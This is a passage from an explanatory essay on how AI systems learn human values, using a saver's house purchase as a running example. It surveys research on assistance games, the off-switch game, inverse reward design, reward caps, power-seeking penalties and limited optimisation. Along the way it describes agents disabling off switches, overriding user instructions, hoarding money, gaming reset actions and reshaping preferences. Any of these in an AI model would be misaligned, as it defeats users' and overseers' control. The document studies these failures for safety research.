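where r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and each x is something that o makes more or less likely. The impact of o on x is the expected value of x if o happens, minus the expected value of x if o doesn't happen. When x either happens or doesn't, this simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x if o) − P(x if not o))

The probabilities are the person's own estimates. Suppose the saver thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of getting a house if she has 3 units of money and a 10 per cent chance if she doesn't. Getting a house is worth 10 to her, and not getting one is worth 0. The impact of the money is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8, and since the money is worth nothing to her in itself, its value is also 8. The table compares her with two other women who have the same beliefs.

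| Woman | Worth of a house | Worth of money in itself | Impact of money | Value of money | Value of money once her parents give her a house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only a house | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Wants only money | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wants both | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Money has a value of 8 for all three, and they would work equally hard for it today. After the gift, an assistant that had stored only the 8 would keep earning money for all of them, while one that had stored the whole row would stop earning it for the woman who wanted only a house.

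De Font-Reaulx cares most about another advantage: the network lets a machine predict values that nobody has shown. He is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone wants. Similarly, a machine could work out that a mortgage offer raising the saver's chance of a house from 10 to 60 per cent is worth 5 to her, even if she has never been offered one.

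The proposal is only a few pages long, and de Font-Reaulx has not tested it. As written, the formula can count the same end twice. Suppose a house is worth 6 in itself and another 4 because the saver would sleep well there and nowhere else. Its value is 10, and the impact of money on getting a house is still 8. But money also affects how well she sleeps, and adding that impact, 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, brings the total to 11.2. To avoid this, users of the formula would have to add up only the direct effects.

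The more basic difficulty is that the formula calculates values from ends and beliefs, while a value learner has to infer ends and beliefs from values. If it observes only a value of 8, it can't tell which row of the table that value came from. The network can represent the answer, but the learner has to find it through comparisons of clips, changed conditions or questions.

Keeping beliefs separate lets the machine correct them. If the saver thinks that lottery tickets will get her a house, the machine can replace her probabilities with better ones and calculate that the tickets are worth almost nothing. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should make such corrections. He asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if he would stop once he knew what smoking does to his health.

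### Asking people

The quickest way to find out why a woman saves may be to ask her. The question "If somebody gave you the house, would you carry on saving?" is directly about the difference between the women in the table. The economist John Ameriks and his colleagues, for example, used hypothetical questions like this to separate older people's wish to leave money to their heirs from their wish to avoid publicly funded nursing care.

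Suppose a researcher asks a widow to divide $100,000 between two accounts, one that can pay only for her care and one that goes only to her children. Unlike the dollars in her bank account, each of these dollars can serve only one purpose, so the division shows how much each purpose matters to her. To test whether she also loves money for itself, the researcher could add a third account that stays in her name but that nobody, including her heirs, can ever spend. Money she put there would be hard to explain as a means, except perhaps to status, if she could show her friends the balance.

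People have nothing at stake when they answer hypothetical questions, and they may not know what they would do. Asking can also change behaviour, as it did in the experiment with jokes.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, build a reward function by asking questions, so the designer never has to infer ends from behaviour. The person lists the objectives of a task and says why each one matters, then why that answer matters, until the remaining objectives cover the task satisfactorily. For a car journey, someone might list avoiding traffic and roadworks, which matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls, which matters because it saves money.

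This is the old philosophical method of asking "why?", but it stops once the task is covered, which may be before it reaches an end in itself. Shi and Knox's list of fundamental objectives includes money, as the cost of the trip, although hardly anyone saves on tolls for the sake of the money itself. Treating money as an end is harmless in a route planner, because the money saved represents everything else the driver might buy, and the planner can only save a few dollars per trip. It would be harmful in a machine that managed all of the driver's finances.

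Next, the designer chooses measurable quantities to stand for the objectives. Because measuring has a cost, Shi and Knox draw a graph of which quantities cause which and use an algorithm to find the lowest-cost set that covers the objectives. A quantity is covered if it is in the set or if everything that directly causes it is covered. Suppose the saver's graph shows that hours of work cause savings, and savings cause a house. If recording whether she has moved in costs 5 and reading her bank balance costs 1, the algorithm picks the bank balance, unless her hours cost even less to record. She correctly said that she wants a house, but the algorithm has replaced that end with a means to it.

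A more complete graph would avoid this by including the decision to buy a house as a second cause, since savings don't make someone a homeowner without it. The bank balance would then no longer be enough by itself. This protection depends on the designer remembering every cause, which is hardest when the end is far removed from the means.

Finally, the person answers "would you rather" questions about invented outcomes, and the answers determine how much weight each quantity gets. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining possible weights. With two quantities, the weights correspond to an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and seven questions narrow it to less than 1 degree. Because the method never reconsiders weights it has ruled out, a single careless answer can permanently exclude the right ones. Shi and Knox take their limits on the number of questions and the running time from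 earlier work on optimisation, and they report no experiments.

### What behaviour cannot settle

All of these methods assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions. They assume that people look ahead when they compare clips, plan well apart from certain biases, or know why they save. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot discover how wants lead to actions from behaviour alone.

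A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner, which turns her rewards into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The table shows four explanations of the saver's behaviour, each of which predicts everything she does.

| What she wants | How she plans |
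|---|---|
| A house | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | She takes whatever action is most rewarding right now |
| Not to have a house | She always does what is worst for her goals |

Observing a person under new conditions does not help, because each explanation can also account for her behaviour there. Amin and Singh, and Cao and colleagues, avoid this problem only by assuming that the agent chooses optimally or nearly so.

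When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They prove that in any reasonable programming language the explanations in the second and third rows are among the simplest that fit, and that the explanation in the fourth row is about as simple as the one in the first. They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation is complicated because it has to specify every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

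People understand one another's wishes fairly well. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation, such as which wishes are likely and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them. They call these normative assumptions and think a small number might be enough for a learner to infer the rest.

Behaviour alone does not show whether people want a resource for its own sake. The participants who earned far more chocolates than they could eat either wanted the chocolates or made a mistake, and their button presses are consistent with either explanation. The experimenters could call the extra earning a mistake only because they assumed that a person does not want chocolates she will never eat, and that people who are happier with fewer are better off. Asking the participants still requires assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour.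 Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

Even a learner that makes the right assumptions faces another difficulty. Many people want money both as a means and as an end, so the learner has to estimate how much they value it as an end. Suppose the saver enjoys having money a little, with a w of 0.2. She would buy the house as soon as she had 3 units. A machine that estimated her w at 0.3 would buy it too, but one that estimated it at 0.35 would keep her money in the bank forever. Her love of money may also grow with her savings, as Mill thought often happens, in which case an estimate from her first years at work would be out of date by the time she could afford the house.

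## Limiting the harm when means and ends are still confused

No inference method rules out a wrong estimate of how much a person enjoys having money, so some researchers look for designs in which such an error does less harm.

Suppose the woman already has the 3 units her house costs, and the machine has only two hypotheses about what she wants. If she wants only the house, buying it is worth 9 to her and keeping the money forever is worth 0. If she wants only wealth, and each unit gives her a reward of 1/3 a day, keeping the money is worth 9 and buying is worth 0.

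### Staying uncertain and asking

In an assistance game, the machine shares a person's reward but doesn't know what it is. It starts with a probability for each reward function she might have, updates these as she acts, and does whatever is best for her on average. It can also ask her what she wants, but questions take up her time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the burden of reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong help. Suppose the right help is worth 9 to her, a question reduces that by 0.5 in total, and she answers truthfully. Asking is then worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, whatever she wants.

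| Probability that she wants only wealth | Buy | Keep the money | Ask first | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.73 | 0.27 | 8.5 | Buys |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | Asks |
| 68% | 2.88 | 6.12 | 8.5 | Asks |
| 99% | 0.09 | 8.91 | 8.5 | Keeps the money |

The machine asks a question unless it is more than about 94 per cent sure of one possibility. In the last row, the 99 per cent is for the earlier learner that assumed a woman still at work knew the price of the house, and the 68 per cent is for the learner that allowed for a mistake. The first learner has the worse model of her, but because it is 99 per cent sure, it never asks the question that would correct that model.

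Whether to ask also depends on what is at stake. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts the same of people, that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious. If the wrong choice would lose the woman 1 instead of 9, a question that loses 0.5 would never be worthwhile, because even a coin toss loses only 0.5 on average. This is a problem for a machine that decides one day at a time. If it is 68 per cent sure that she loves money, keeping her savings for one more day loses 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.29 on average, less than asking does, so it would put off asking every day and never buy the house. A machine that plans further ahead would ask at once, because asking now is worth 8.5 and waiting a day to ask is worth 8.26.

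*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The paper proves that if the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better when the robot thinks its plan might be good or bad for her, because she stops only the plans that would harm her.

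The result changes if the woman makes mistakes. Suppose waiting for her decision does no harm, but she chooses wrongly one time in ten. A machine that is 95 per cent sure she wants the house does better by buying it without consulting her, because it will be right more often than she will. Acting without consulting the person is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that is wrongly confident will also act without consulting a competent adult.

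Even if the woman speaks up without being asked, the machine may not believe her. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that she loves wealth, and thinks that one in ten of her instructions is a slip. After she tells it to buy the house, it is still 92 per cent sure that she loves wealth. This falls to 55 per cent after a second request and 12 per cent after a third, so she has to ask three times. If it had started with a probability of zero that she wanted the house, no number of requests would persuade it.

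The method therefore depends heavily on the starting probabilities. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), as in most work on assistance games, both players know the probability of every goal in advance. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while its own game has about 10⁴⁰⁰. A larger set of goals is less likely to omit the true one, but somebody still has to decide how likely each goal is.

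Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, adds that uncertainty changes a machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more. If the woman is unreachable, the machine may as well maximise the average of the possible reward functions, and at 68 per cent it would keep the money. He also warns that a machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The saver's machine could do this by teaching her to enjoy her bank balance.

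### Treating instructions as evidence

The saver might simply tell the machine to make her bank balance as large as possible, because until now a larger balance has always brought the house closer. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that machines treat a stated reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. They assume that she had certain situations in mind, and was more likely to choose a reward function that works well there:

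P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour in those situations)

The number β measures how good she is at choosing. Suppose β is 0.5, the machine initially gives each of her two possible wishes a probability of 50 per cent, and she could have said either "maximise my balance" or "get me a house". If she was thinking only of the time when she was still saving, she would have gone to work every day under either instruction. The machine therefore learns nothing from her choice of words, and its probabilities stay at 50 per cent.

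If she was thinking of a day when she had 3 units and the house was for sale, "maximise my balance" would have lost her the house. A woman who wanted the house would say this with probability 1/(1 + e^4.5), or about 1 per cent, so the machine can be 99 per cent sure that she wants wealth. In the other setting, the same words give the machine no evidence about what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the idea with an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't handle it sensibly. A reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on lawns and paths, so the robot should consider that she may have meant to penalise it. In their small simulation, a robot that reasoned like this and planned cautiously went round the lava, while a robot that took the stated reward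 literally drove through it.

A cautious machine can choose the plan with the best worst case, which *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists among several options. For the saver, buying and keeping the money for ever both have a worst case of 0. Now there might also be a small flat that costs 1 unit and gives a reward of 6 to someone who wants a home. If the saver wants a home, buying the flat would be worth 5.4 to her. If she loves wealth, buying it would leave her with 2 units, worth 6. The flat's worst case is 5.4, so the machine would choose it as a compromise.

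This kind of caution can also lead to hoarding. A robot that avoids unfamiliar ground stays on the grass and the paths and keeps off the lava. A machine that has only ever seen the woman save would likewise keep her money in the bank and avoid buying the house. Keeping the money today and deciding tomorrow looks safe, since a woman who wants the house loses only 0.9 by waiting and a woman who loves wealth loses nothing. But if the machine learns nothing overnight, the same reasoning applies the next day. The method also needs to know which situations the woman had in mind, and people rarely say.

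### Ceilings and set points

A designer might instead limit how much reward the machine can get from money. The effect depends on what the limit applies to.

Suppose the machine gets a reward of 1 a day for each unit in the woman's account, up to 3 units, and a one-time reward of 10 for buying the house, with a discount factor of 0.9 a day. The cap stops it from sending her to work to earn more than 3 units. But it never buys the house, because keeping the 3 units for ever is worth 30 and buying the house is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.

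A better approach is to reward the machine by how much it closes the gap to a set point, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger. If the set point is 3 units, saving earns a total reward of 3 and holding the money earns nothing more. Spending the money loses 3, but the house is worth 10, so the machine buys at once. If the set point were 10 units, the machine would send the woman to work for another seven days before buying. The right set point is the price of the house, so the designer needs to know what the money is for in order to choose it.

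Even a well-chosen limit may fail if the machine has trouble learning, as an experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* shows. Chase Metoyer trained agents in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent was rewarded for reaching the goal, and it also had three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the drive was the sum of the squared needs. At each step, the agent's extra reward was the reduction in the drive. Over a whole run, these reductions add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so they can never total more than the starting drive, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

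Some agents could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero. Their best plan was to use it once or twice and still reach the goal. That plan was worth at least 1.46, about twice the most an agent could get without solving the task. Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the task, compared with 2 of 80 when it was available. In the other grid world, the figures were 20 of 20 without it and 0 of 20 with it. The agents with the reset action behaved almost at random, kept their needs low and collected over 90 per cent of the maximum reward for relieving them.

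In one comparison, the signal was useful until agents could reset it. In the same setting, all 20 runs succeeded with the signal and no reset action, 11 with the task reward alone, and 1 with the signal and the reset action. With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did.

Metoyer wrote down his predictions before most of the experiments, and 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. For example, he expected only about 3 of the 20 runs to succeed at a price of 0.1. He also expected some agents in the second world to keep relieving a need by dropping and picking up a key, but nearly all of them had stopped by the end of training. Starting agents near the goal early in training did not reduce this habit in the first world either.

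He suspects, but did not test, that almost random behaviour already earned nearly all of the capped reward, which drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. He used one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings, so other algorithms might cope better.

The saver's machine could neglect the house in a similar way if it could take out a loan every evening to bring her account up to 3 units. A fee for each loan might prevent this, as the penalty for resets did, but only if the designer had thought of loans.

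### Penalising changes in the machine's own power

Another approach leaves the machine's goal as it is and penalises it for becoming more powerful. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls his method attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the machine a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each of them the machine learns Qᵢ, the total reward it could collect if it took a given action now and then pursued that goal. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these totals, compared with doing nothing for one step:

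penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(state, action) − Qᵢ(state, do nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ Σ Qᵢ(state, do nothing)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner reasons that if an action hardly affects the machine's ability to pursue random goals, the machine will probably still be able to pursue the correct goal once the designers have fixed their mistake.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, a machine that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A penalty on losses alone would therefore not discourage the machine from doing this.

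Turner tested the method in five small grid worlds, with hazards such as a crate that could get stuck in a corner and an off switch that the agent could disable. An ordinary learner caused the unwanted side effect in three of them. The full method avoided it in all five, but a version that penalised only losses disabled the off switch. Five random reward functions were enough, and none had to resemble the correct one.

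Suppose the machine controls the saver's account. Its ability to pursue the extra goals totals 10 when the account is empty and rises by 2 with each unit in it. The task reward for getting her the house is 1, λ is 0.67, and we can ignore discounting.

| Step | Ability if it does nothing | Ability if it acts | Deducted from its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the first unit | 10 | 12 | 0.13 |
| Earn the second unit | 12 | 14 | 0.11 |
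| Earn the third unit | 14 | 16 | 0.10 |
| Buy the house | 16 | 10 | 0.25 |

The deductions total 0.59, so the machine still gets her the house. If the house cost 10 units, the deductions would total 1.23, more than the value the machine places on the house, and it would not start saving. The penalty applies in the same way to money she needs and money she doesn't. Turner found that when λ was above 1, his agents never finished tasks in which reaching the goal ended the run, because finishing meant giving up every other ability. He suggests starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

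The method does discourage a sudden seizure of wealth. If the machine had 3 units and took 100 from someone else, its ability would rise from 16 to 216, and the deduction would be about 8.4. If it gathered the same 100 units one at a time, the deductions would total only about 1.8, because each new unit is a smaller share of the machine's existing ability. Once it had 100 units, the deduction for the next would be only 0.006. Turner's formula therefore hardly restrains a machine that accumulates gradually. He also allows designers to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which could keep the deduction for each unit from shrinking.

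The penalty also doesn't help if the machine already has her money and never spends it, because the method was designed to avoid dramatic side effects and this failure has none. Keeping 3 units in the bank amounts to doing nothing, so it incurs no penalty, while buying the house does.

The choice of comparison matters too, because a machine that compared the present with a world in which it had never acted would have a reason to buy the house, collect its reward and then sell the house to restore its former abilities. In one of Turner's grid worlds, agents that used this comparison rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt, where it would break. He avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Turner says his thesis offers no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

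### Limiting optimisation

A proxy reward often does little harm until a capable machine optimises it hard, which suggests limiting how hard the machine may optimise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied this mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In their model, the designer chooses a proxy reward function in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how the world works and maximises the proxy.

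Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world, so it is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second understands the world perfectly and maximises a random reward function, which could mean rearranging the world until it is unrecognisable. They call an outcome catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold set between those of the two agents.

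They then prove a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward function to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here v is the safety threshold, and u is the expected true reward from maximising a random goal, plus half its standard deviation. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. The bound grows as p falls because any one safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to name many alternatives.

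With v at 0.5 and u at 0.01, the expression in brackets is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive if outcomes are much harder to attain or safe ones much rarer, and Marklund and colleagues expect both in real applications. They estimate that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

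The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that knows a woman likes living in her house with a blue door can infer nothing about whether she would like it with a green door. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that are equally good. Marklund and colleagues use the special case where all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together to argue that grouping barely reduces the requirement. Their conclusion seems wrong for the saver. A capable machine could almost certainly bring about some history in which she owns a house, even though nobody can guarantee one exact history of her life. For that group p is close to 1, so the bound is only about 2 bits.

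The theorem also assumes that, given the true reward function, the proxy doesn't depend on how the world works. A learner that has mistaken value for reward breaks this assumption, because the value of money depends on what money can buy. The learner also has all the information it needs, since anybody who knew the saver's world could work out her true rewards from her values. The reward at wealth 2, for instance, is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. The machine still never buys the house, because it treats her values as rewards. The bound therefore describes a different danger from the one in the researchers' earlier theorem about comparisons, though a real machine might face both.

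Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can do better than either extreme, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The limited agent starts from a mixture of the best plans available to somebody with no information. It then maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the starting mixture

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This λ measures how hard the agent optimises, so a higher one means less restraint. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some positive λ produce a better result than the starting mixture, as long as some of the plans in it turn out better than others. Under the conditions of the first theorem, full optimisation of a proxy with too little information is catastrophic.

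The law guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. The machine that mistook the saver's value function for her reward has a different proxy, which gives the totals listed earlier for her four plans at wealth 3. The table shows what she gets on average from two starting mixtures of these plans. In the first, all four are equally likely. The second imitates people, who in this example buy at once 90 per cent of the time, wait a day 8 per cent, wait for ever 1 per cent, and give up 1 per cent.

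| λ | Starting from equal chances | Starting from what people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.28 | 8.75 |
| 0.01 | 3.51 | 8.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

Here optimising harder always makes her worse off, since the proxy ranks the worst plan first. The restraint still helps, because a machine that stays close to what people do nearly always buys the house. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. But the benefit comes entirely from the starting point, not from the learned reward.

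A moderate amount of optimisation can help when more of the resource is good up to a point. The woman whose machine counted only her income was best off with 8 hours of work a day. Ideally the machine would have stopped there, but her income kept rising steadily past that point, so its measurements wouldn't have shown when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses this difficulty to argue for a limit on general-purpose AI. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper argues that we cannot find the point at which a measure fails in advance, and that a limit is needed because loss of control would be irreversible. The argument supports caution, but it doesn't tell a designer where to set λ.

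Limits also reduce what an agent can achieve, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest instead letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants while it works, from feedback, its own questions and what it observes. They prove theorems only for reward functions fixed in advance, and leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.
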